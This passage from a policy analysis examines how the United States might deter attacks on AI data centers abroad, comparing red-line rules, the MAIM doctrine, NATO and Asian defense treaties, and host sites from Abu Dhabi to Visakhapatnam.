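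Each of these difficulties lowers the chance of retaliation, and their effects multiply. In the earlier example, an extra chance of retaliation above 12.5 percent was enough to deter an attack. Suppose American intelligence has an 80 percent chance of identifying the attacker, the host has a 50 percent chance of agreeing to release the evidence, and the president has a 30 percent chance of retaliating if both happen. The overall chance is 12 percent, slightly too low to deter the attack. If the host agreed beforehand to share evidence, raising its figure to 90 percent, the overall chance would be about 22 percent. But if the president would impose only sanctions that hurt the attacker a quarter as much as the retaliation in the earlier example, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent.

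### A national AI deterrence strategy

One proposal is for Washington to decide in advance how it would respond. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. The agenda, published in July, came out of a project by RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems.

The researchers interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited, which helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added more ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort the projects would take. The researchers then converted the importance ratings to a much steeper scale, on which a 5 became 100, a 4 became 10, a 3 became 1, a 2 became 0 and a 1 became −10.

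The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance, with an average of 46.89, just ahead of sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies, with 46.75. (The strategy's own chapter labels it number 10, which contradicts the ranking tables.) The order depends on the steep scale. The published averages and spreads suggest that nine people rated the strategy, and that four of them gave it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. Twelve people rated intelligence sharing, and eleven gave it a 4 or a 5. On the original scale, intelligence sharing would have ranked higher, by 4.33 to 4.0. Several experts therefore considered a deterrence strategy extremely important, but the experts as a group agreed less about it than about sharing intelligence.

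The strategy did badly on cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated as

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The strategy scored 0.18, compared with 2.29 for a public library of security guidance whose importance was only 8.75. A low score can mean that a project is difficult, that other people are already working on it, or both. Gekker and colleagues write that only senior officials could finish the strategy, that the work would span at least five departments and agencies, and that no office is currently responsible for it.

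The strategy would consist of a detailed, largely classified framework to guide officials on which responses suit which attacks, and a short public statement that deliberately gives less detail. The framework could prevent contradictory statements like President Trump's after Abqaiq. The public statement is meant to worry attackers without committing the president to a particular response.

This split is less useful to a host country. Emirati officials could not read the classified framework unless Washington showed it to them, and the public statement might be too vague for them to know whether it covered their campus. The proposal refers throughout to American AI systems and infrastructure, and mentions companies' international operations only as a possible source of tension with security requirements. It does not specify whether a building that G42 owns and OpenAI rents would count as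 American.

### What current American policy promises

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, released in March 2026, leaves the same gap. It promises to disable threats to the United States and not to "confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm", so an attacker should expect that a cyberattack could lead to sanctions or even bombing. The strategy lists data centers among America's critical infrastructure and promises to secure the AI industry's technology, "including our data centers", but it does not define "our" or mention AI infrastructure abroad. It also says that American companies and allies should not have to face sophisticated attackers alone, but that allies must carry a fair share of the cost.

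None of this sets a red line, because it does not identify an act that would trigger a response. The strategy also ignores how American military action provokes cyberattacks, according to a critique from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). States that cannot match American forces have a strong reason to retaliate with cyberattacks, and Iranian-aligned hackers have reportedly broken into US critical infrastructure since the war began.

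In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, written soon after the March strikes on Amazon, Emily Harding makes a much firmer proposal, that the United States announce that it regards an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on itself. It would not name the companies, so that many could benefit and the president would keep some discretion. Harding wants Washington to meet the policy's first test with "decisive force". The declaration would adopt, for American policy only, a view that the International Court of Justice refused to accept for American-owned ships.

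### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Those proposals assume that the United States wants to stop all sabotage of its AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

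Under MAIM, a state that tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals would expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin by spying, then secretly disrupt training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and finally bomb them. Since every leading state could do this to the others, none would gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. They want governments to make it more stable by communicating clearly about how a conflict could escalate and by building large data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

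*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) diagrams a similar competition, in which each state tries to increase its own supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers while reducing its rival's. Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned the diagram into a working simulation, so it lists possible targets but provides no evidence on whether the threats would keep anyone from racing.

MAIM is hard to apply to a campus in Abu Dhabi. If China wanted to slow an American project, it could sabotage the Emirati site with less risk than one in Texas, because Beijing would expect a weaker response. But destroying the Emirati site would probably not stop the project, since the United States would have at least as much new capacity at home under the campus agreement. The attack would work better as a warning, but the UAE would suffer the damage even though it had not chosen the project and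 might be unable to stop it.

MAIM also conflicts with a promise to defend every data center. If Washington treated any sabotage as an attack on the United States, a worried rival could no longer count on sabotage as a way to resist American dominance without risking war. A MAIM supporter might therefore want the red line to exclude secret sabotage of the most dangerous training projects. The UAE would not want that exception, especially if the same campus handled its hospitals' records.

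The theory depends on rivals knowing what is happening inside a data center. From outside, a campus training a dangerous model may look much like one answering millions of ordinary questions, so a state could attack the wrong site or miss the right one. MAIM also does little to explain Iran's strikes in 2026, which were not an attempt to prevent American dominance in AI.

### Four ways to draw the line

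A declared policy needs a rule for which attacks would trigger a response. The rule could depend on where the data center is, who owns it, what work it does or how much harm the attack causes.

Suppose that in peacetime, after the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE campus is finished, hackers break into its cooling controls. The chips shut themselves down before they overheat, and the hackers wipe the servers that operators need to restart them. Nobody is hurt and the hardware survives. Some customers move to other data centers within hours, but several Emirati agencies cannot, and the campus takes a week to recover. An unknown group claims responsibility, but American intelligence privately blames Iran. G42 owns the building and the cooling system, and an American company owns the chips.

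| Line drawn by | Does this attack cross it? | How an attacker could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The UAE's line, yes; an American line, only if it expressly covers the UAE | Attack systems in another country that the campus depends on |
| Ownership | Unclear, because the hackers damaged Emirati equipment and idled American chips | Aim at the parts that the host owns |
| Workload | Only if protected work was running there | Claim not to have known what was running |
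| Size of effect | Yes, if several days' outage is enough; no, if the line requires deaths or lasting damage | Stop just short of the threshold, and repeat |

A territorial rule is the simplest, and it lets the host decide whether to ask for help. But computer systems can cross borders. Under this rule, the shutdown in Abu Dhabi would count as an attack on the United States if the hackers wiped control software running in Virginia, but not if they did the same damage to servers in Abu Dhabi.

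Under Harding's proposal, whether an attack is covered depends on who owns the target. This protects American companies wherever they build, but it gives an attacker an incentive to disable American chips by damaging equipment that someone else owns. Washington could remove that incentive by covering attacks that interrupt an American company's work, whoever owns the damaged equipment. The promise to respond would then extend to power stations, contractors and cables across the Gulf, and an attacker might reasonably doubt that the United States would fight over all of them.

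A rule based on workload would follow American interests most closely, because the government has more reason to respond to an attack that stops military planning than to one that delays an advertising company's new model. But neither the attacker nor the public can see what a data center was running, and Washington would not want to publish a list. A warning that some unnamed sites do protected work might make an attacker more cautious about all of them, but it would also support Iran's claim that commercial data centers serve the American military.

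Judging an attack by its effect avoids arguments about who owns the data center and who its customers are, but someone has to choose the threshold. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the campus at $37.9 billion. Spread evenly over five years, that is about $146 million for each lost week, before counting customers' losses. If the threshold were $1 billion, an attacker could shut the campus for a week six times without reaching it, because the damage by this measure would total only $876 million. The protector could add up attacks over a year if it could show that the same state was behind them.

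This rule could also put well-prepared operators at a disadvantage. After the same attack, a careless operator that took a month to restore service would qualify for American help, while a well-prepared one that restored it in a day might not. Judging the attack by the harm it would probably have done to a reasonably prepared site would be fairer, but much easier to dispute.

The size of the effect seems the most useful test of whether to respond to this attack, because the other three tests depend on details that an attacker can exploit or may not know. That test does not establish who should respond. The United States would still need the host's evidence and probably its request for help.

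### Objections to a declared red line

The first worry is entrapment, in which a commitment draws the protector into a conflict it would rather avoid. A host might take more risks with a hostile neighbor if it expected American support, and hackers from a third country might leave false clues to start a fight. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if training clusters that are slow to replace become concentrated abroad, the United States may gradually have to take on new defense commitments to protect them.

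In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), the political scientist Michael Beckley examined American military conflicts from 1948 to 2010 and found only five in which allies might have drawn the United States in. One reason was that American leaders used the loopholes in their alliances. A promise to answer the first cyberattack with decisive force would have fewer loopholes. Gekker and colleagues propose graduated responses, which carry less risk of entrapment because the president could fulfill that commitment with sanctions.

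A promise of protection might also encourage companies to build in dangerous places. Scroll.in quoted Sam Zabin of CSIS as saying that American government and industry leaders had "prioritised expansion over kinetic risk mitigation", meaning protection from physical attack. Harding also suggests that the government consider acting as a backup insurer if private policies do not pay for acts of war. At the 1 percent annual risk used earlier, free insurance for Stargate UAE would be worth $379 million a year to whoever would otherwise bear the loss, and would make Abu Dhabi look like a cheaper place to build than it is.

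Washington could reply by making protection conditional, charging for insurance and covering only sites with tested backups, separate control networks and an agreement to share evidence. Lawfare points out that American regulators lack jurisdiction over data centers abroad, but the Commerce Department can attach conditions to chip exports, as it has already done to keep the hardware from China. Washington also bears some responsibility for the risk if it made these investments the "loyalty test" that Responsible Statecraft describes.

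The hardest objection to answer is that an attacker may test the threat and the United States may not carry it out. In 2012 President Obama described the use of chemical weapons in Syria as a red line. The next year, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Obama asked Congress to approve air strikes, then accepted a Russian-backed deal under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Critics concluded that American threats meant little. Supporters replied that the threat had removed more chemical weapons than bombing would have, although Syria later used them again.

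A red line for data centers would be easier to test than Obama's, because hackers can start with a small attack and deny it. Iran has also hit Amazon repeatedly without a separate American response, so it would have good reason to doubt a new declaration. Harding proposes using force at the first test. That might restore belief in the threat, but bombing Iran over a week's outage in which nobody died would look excessive to most governments, and perhaps to the host country. If the president then declined to use force, making the declaration would have been worse than staying silent.

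The United States could avoid much of this by publicly promising only what it would almost always do. It could promise to help with repairs, investigate with the host and penalize any state it identifies as responsible, while leaving military action possible. Gekker and colleagues also warn that publicly designating AI sites as strategic assets may advertise their value and their weaknesses. Sharing intelligence avoids that problem because it can be done privately, and it makes an attack less likely to succeed even if the attacker doubts American threats. However, Harding reports that even companies with staff who hold security clearances find the information they receive from the government thin, inconsistent or late.

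## Norway, Britain, South Korea, Japan and India as hosts

No Gulf state has a mutual defense treaty with the United States. Norway, Britain, South Korea and Japan do, but India does not. All five countries have attracted plans for large AI data centers, and comparing them with the Gulf gives some idea of how much a treaty protects a data center.

### The projects

The data center company Nscale is building the Norwegian site for OpenAI at Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that a contractor has started work on three buildings totaling 100 megawatts and plans to finish them in 2027.

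Microsoft confirmed in October 2026 that it had withdrawn from a 2025 agreement to lease capacity at Nscale's site in Loughton, near London, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). The site was to have 23,040 Nvidia chips, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reports that Nscale says it is still committed to the £2 billion project, but that grid power has been delayed until the 2030s.

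In South Korea, SK Telecom and Amazon are building a data center in the industrial city of Ulsan. It began as a 100-megawatt project due to open in the second half of 2027, and SK Telecom now wants to expand it to 1 gigawatt, according to Lee (2026), in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*.

The largest Japanese proposal is less certain and has less American involvement. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund that part-owns G42, is considering leading the investment in a 500-megawatt site in Akita, in northern Honshu. The UAE could invest up to $6.3 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Mubadala considers JPY 1 trillion investment in new Akita AI data centre*. Amazon's existing cloud regions in Tokyo and Osaka are more obvious American targets.

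Google is building its largest data center outside the United States at Visakhapatnam, a port on India's southeast coast. The New Indian Express' *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026) puts the cost at $15 billion and describes excavators clearing farmland while residents protest over water, power and jobs. The planned capacity is 1 gigawatt, according to Satya's *Google In Vizag* (2026). The state's chief minister has promised to open it on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day, according to Aruna's *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (2026).

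The distances in the table are rough straight lines to the adversary's nearest territory.

| Site | Likely adversary | Distance (km) | US forces in the country | US commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | Russia | 450 | Visiting units and stored equipment | NATO's Article 5 |
| Loughton, Britain | Russia | 1,350 | About 10,000 | NATO's Article 5 |
| Ulsan, South Korea | North Korea | 330 | About 28,500 | 1953 treaty |
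| Akita, Japan | North Korea, China, Russia | 850 from North Korea | About 55,000 | 1960 treaty |
| Visakhapatnam, India | Pakistan, China | 1,450 from Pakistan, 1,200 from China | No bases | None |

At least one likely adversary of each host has missiles that can reach the site.

### What NATO has promised Norway and Britain

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each ally must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary". Armed force is one option, but an ally could also send air defense batteries or impose sanctions and argue that it had complied. Old Dominion University's *Nato Article Five*, a student briefing, describes the article as a promise to consult and decide. This slightly understates the obligation, because Article 5 requires each ally to assist, while Article 4 covers consultation.

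The allies must also agree that an armed attack has taken place, as CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out. One reluctant government could therefore hold up a joint response to a strike on Narvik. But it could not stop the United States or Britain from helping Norway on their own, because the UN Charter allows that. The allies have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

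The text of NATO's Article 5 requires no more of a president than Trump's order on Qatar does. The treaty is more believable because the Senate approved it, a 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO without the consent of the Senate or Congress, and the allies have a joint command and shared defense plans. Trump has still cast doubt on it, telling reporters in June 2025 that there were "numerous definitions" of Article 5.

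NATO's Article 5 would cover an attack on Nscale's buildings in Narvik, whoever owned the chips, because the buildings are in Norway. Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain are outside the treaty's area. In 2021 a NATO official told Janes that attacks on space-related ground sites outside that area could "absolutely" count, depending on where the effects were felt. The same reasoning could apply to a Gulf data center that European hospitals relied on, but NATO has not extended it that far.

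### Cyberattacks on NATO members

NATO declared in 2014 that a cyberattack could lead it to invoke Article 5. Jamie Shea, then a NATO official, explained in ITPro's *NATO adds cyber threats to collective response list* that the alliance had deliberately not said how severe the attack would have to be. Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary general, later wrote in an article published by NATO that a "serious" one could be enough. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an official said the allies might treat the cumulative effect of several malicious operations as an armed attack, according to The Express Tribune's *Cyberattack on NATO could trigger collective defence clause*. Counting operations together would partly address an attacker who shuts down a data center campus for a week at a time and keeps each attack below the threshold.

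Iran tested the policy a few months later, in July 2022, when hackers working for the Iranian state erased data and shut down government services in Albania, a NATO member that shelters an Iranian opposition group. Albania considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. It expelled Iran's diplomats in September, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Within days, hackers struck again, attacking the computers that Albania's border police used.

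The Albanian case is probably the best guide to what would happen if Iran broke into the cooling controls of a European data center. The NATO allies publicly blamed Iran within two months, much faster than anyone had blamed it for Shamoon, and American experts helped to investigate. But Albania's NATO membership had not prevented the attack, and Albania was attacked again after the allies responded.

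In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in western Norway and let water out for four hours. Nobody was hurt. In August the head of Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. If the hackers had controlled a data center's systems for four hours, they could have done far more damage, but Norway would have found it just as hard to call that an armed attack.

### The Baltic cables

NATO has more experience with damaged cables. In October 2023 a Chinese-owned ship, the Newnew Polar Bear, dragged its anchor across a gas pipeline and telecoms cables in the Gulf of Finland. China admitted the following year that the ship had damaged the pipeline, but called it an accident in a storm. In November 2024 two more cables failed within about a day of each other, one between Sweden and Lithuania and the other between Finland and Germany. Investigators suspected another Chinese ship, the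 Yi Peng 3. Germany's defense minister said nobody believed these cables had been cut by accident, but Swedish investigators eventually concluded that they could not tell whether the damage was deliberate.

Finland reacted more forcefully on Christmas Day 2024, when a power cable to Estonia failed along with several telecoms cables. Finnish officers boarded the tanker Eagle S, which was carrying Russian oil, and took it into Finnish waters. Prosecutors charged the captain and two other officers. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because the damage had happened outside Finland's territorial waters. That left prosecution to the ship's flag state or the defendants' home countries.

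No ally publicly asked its partners to invoke Article 5 over these incidents. In January 2025 NATO launched Baltic Sentry, a patrol by frigates, aircraft and naval drones, to watch the cables and make it easier to catch ships damaging them. The damage continued, and on 31 December 2025 Finland seized another ship, the Fitburg, over a broken cable to Estonia.

The patrols are deterrence by denial. The allies could not confidently threaten punishment because they did not know whether the cause was Russian sabotage or bad seamanship. In early 2025 some American and European officials told The Washington Post that accidents were the likelier explanation. If so, restraint was right, though a saboteur could have learned from it that using an anchor as a weapon carries fairly little risk of punishment. Treaty membership did help in one respect, because it let Finland call on allied ships and aircraft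 within weeks, under an existing command, without first negotiating an agreement to receive them.

### The treaties with Japan and South Korea

The American treaties with Japan and South Korea promise a less automatic response than Article 5 appears to. In the 1960 treaty with Japan, each country recognizes that an armed attack on either of them in territory Japan administers would endanger its own peace and safety, and undertakes to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution. The 1953 treaty with South Korea uses nearly the same words for attacks in the Pacific area. The Senate approved that treaty on the understanding that it covers only an armed attack from outside, on territory the United States recognizes as lawfully under South Korean control. A missile that hit Ulsan or Akita would clearly qualify, but neither treaty specifies how the United States must respond.

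In April 2019 the American and Japanese foreign and defense ministers jointly said that a cyberattack could, in some circumstances, count as an armed attack under the treaty. They would decide case by case, after consulting each other. This is close to NATO's position, which also sets no threshold. A decision by two governments should be quicker than one that needs 32. American and South Korean leaders agreed in 2023 to discuss how their own treaty applies in cyberspace.

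South Korea has had a defense treaty with the United States and American troops on its soil for more than seventy years. North Korea has not tried to invade again in that time, but it has attacked on a smaller scale. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, which the North denied. That November, North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong Island and killed four people. South Korean guns fired back, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier to an exercise but did not attack. In March 2013 data-wiping malware disabled tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters in a single afternoon. Seoul blamed the North, and neither ally publicly retaliated by force.

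A strike on a data center would look more like these incidents than like an invasion. South Korea's government would have to decide whether retaliating was worth the risk to Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Ulsan is too far south for most of that artillery to reach, but North Korea's ballistic missiles can reach it.

### If someone attacked the Google campus in India

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025 with aircraft, missiles and drones after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Visakhapatnam was far from the fighting. Most of Pakistan's conventional missiles cannot fly the 1,450 kilometers to the city, and the ballistic missiles that can were built to carry nuclear warheads. If Pakistan fired one at a data center there, India could not be sure whether the warhead was nuclear until it landed. Such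 an attack would be extremely dangerous for Pakistan and is therefore unlikely, regardless of any promise from Washington.

Visakhapatnam is less safe than its distance from the border suggests. It is the headquarters of India's eastern fleet, and India builds its nuclear-armed submarines there. A Pakistani submarine, probably sent to hunt an Indian aircraft carrier, sank just off the harbor in the 1971 war. The naval base brings defenses, but it also gives Pakistan and China a reason to target the area. Submarine internet cables come ashore in the city, which is part of its attraction for Google, but they are also another target for saboteurs.

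India would respond to an attack itself, as it did in 2025. The United States has called India a "major defense partner" since 2016 and signed a ten-year framework for defense cooperation with it in October 2025, but neither obliges the United States to fight for India. India would probably not ask for that help, because successive Indian governments have refused alliances and resisted outside involvement in their dispute with Pakistan. Without a request, the United States would again have trouble claiming collective self-defense.

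The American record suggests that Washington would try to mediate between India and Pakistan. On the second day of their 2025 fighting, Vice President JD Vance said the conflict was "fundamentally none of our business", but within two days American officials were phoning both governments to stop it, and Trump announced the ceasefire. Washington also needs Pakistan, which brokered the April 2026 truce with Iran.

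Even American deaths have not changed this pattern. Gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, including six Americans. The United States urged India not to retaliate militarily, and the FBI helped to investigate. American courts convicted one of the planners, and the United States extradited another suspect to India in 2025. If a similar group attacked the Google campus, the United States would probably help to investigate, prosecute suspects and again urge India to show restraint.

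### Does a treaty make the building safer?

No public report describes a missile or drone strike on an American data center in any of these five countries. That proves very little because, unlike Iran, none of their adversaries was at war with the United States. A fairer test would compare sites that face the same enemy in the same war.

Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had hit a Ukrainian government data center with a cruise missile early in its invasion. Ukraine had changed its law just before the war to let government data leave the country, and it moved much of that data to commercial data centers elsewhere in Europe. Russia kept bombing Ukraine but has not openly fired missiles at those data centers, although they did the same work for the same government. Distance does not explain the difference well, because Poland borders Ukraine and Russian missiles can easily reach it. Russia's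 aims explain some of it, since Russia wanted Ukrainian territory and did not want a wider war, but it wanted to avoid that war largely because of NATO.

This is good evidence that an alliance can protect a data center from open attack. It does not show how much of the protection came from the treaty rather than from the American troops in Poland or the nuclear weapons of three allies, since Russia faced all of them together. Troops alone do not seem to be enough, because Iran attacked the UAE and Bahrain, which had American forces but no treaty. A treaty might not have protected them either, when the United States was already bombing Iran.

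The alliance has protected its members much less well from covert attack. In March 2024 a few young men working for Russia's Wagner Group used a can of petrol to set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, in east London, that held aid for Ukraine and Starlink satellite equipment. Leyton is about ten kilometers from Loughton. A British court sent the ringleader to prison for 17 years. Britain's nuclear weapons, the thousands of American personnel in the country and its distance from Russia did not prevent the attack.

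It helps to split the yearly risk to a site into two parts:

risk = w × h

where w is the chance that the host finds itself in a war that year and h is the chance that the enemy then hits the site. A treaty mainly lowers w. Distance and air defenses mainly lower h. Suppose that a treaty ally close to its enemy has w = 1 percent and h = 50 percent, which gives a risk of 0.5 percent. A distant country without a treaty might have w = 5 percent and h = 2 percent, for a risk of only 0.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a remote site can be safer than an allied one.

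A defense treaty with the United States can also make a host country more likely to be attacked. If China and the United States fought over Taiwan, China would have strong reasons to strike American bases in Japan, and it could then strike Japanese data centers that served American forces. India, which has no such treaty, might well stay out of that war. Japan's treaty reduces the danger of a Chinese or North Korean attack on Japan alone but increases the danger from an American war elsewhere. Hosting American bases increased the same danger for the Gulf states in 2026.

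### Should the most sensitive compute stay with treaty allies?

Some American officials and analysts would like to keep the most sensitive computing at home or in treaty allies. That includes training the strongest models, storing their weights and running military work. The best reason is that the United States has already promised to defend these allies. A cluster in Norway adds little to that commitment, while one in Abu Dhabi may gradually create a new one, as Brookings warned. Allies also already have ways to share secret intelligence and investigate an attack together, and a treaty is harder for the next president to drop than an executive order.

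The case for allied hosts is weaker for theft, which is the main danger to model weights. A defense treaty does not stop a spy in the server room. Protection against theft depends on how well the operator checks its staff and guards its network, and Washington can use export licenses to set standards for both as easily for G42 as for Nscale.

The main argument against hosting in these allied countries is electricity. Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, blames the power supply for Microsoft's departure from Loughton. Norway has plentiful hydropower but not enough grid capacity. According to Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*, Nscale wants to build a 1-gigawatt data center in the Helgeland district but could connect it only if other applicants dropped out of the grid queue, which is already full. The UAE finished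 the buildings for its first 200 megawatts during a war, while none of the new projects in the allied countries is due to open before 2027.

Delaying a data center can cost a company more than the risk of attack. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $37.9 billion, so a 1 percent annual chance of total loss has an expected cost of about $1.9 billion over five years. If the cluster has a useful life of five years, each year of use is worth at least $7.6 billion to an owner who expects to recover the cost. A company that could open a year earlier in the Gulf would therefore gain by building there unless it put the risk of total loss above roughly 4 percent a year. That figure is plausible for the UAE after 2026. The calculation also leaves out costs that the company does not pay, including those of an American war.

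Supporters of building in the Gulf add that countries refused American chips will buy Chinese ones. There was little sign of this up to 2024. Richardson and colleagues found that Chinese companies operated 8 percent of the projects in their data but only 5 percent by value, and almost none by value of the projects with reported AI uses. American companies were the only identified source of operator-linked investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. Those figures probably understate China's share, and they predate its recent progress in chips and models. The argument also depends on the partner. The UAE's G42 used Huawei equipment until Washington objected, so the UAE could plausibly return to Chinese suppliers. India is much less likely to turn to them, because it has restricted Chinese technology companies since the two countries' soldiers fought on their border in 2020.

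One compromise would be to train the strongest models at home or in treaty allies and let other partners run finished ones. This would protect the training run, but a data center needs a copy of a model's weights to run it, so the most valuable product of training would still go abroad. To keep the weights at home, American companies would have to offer Gulf customers weaker models or answer their requests from another country. The UAE wants computing on its own soil partly to keep its government's data in the country, and it has been promised access to the most advanced models.
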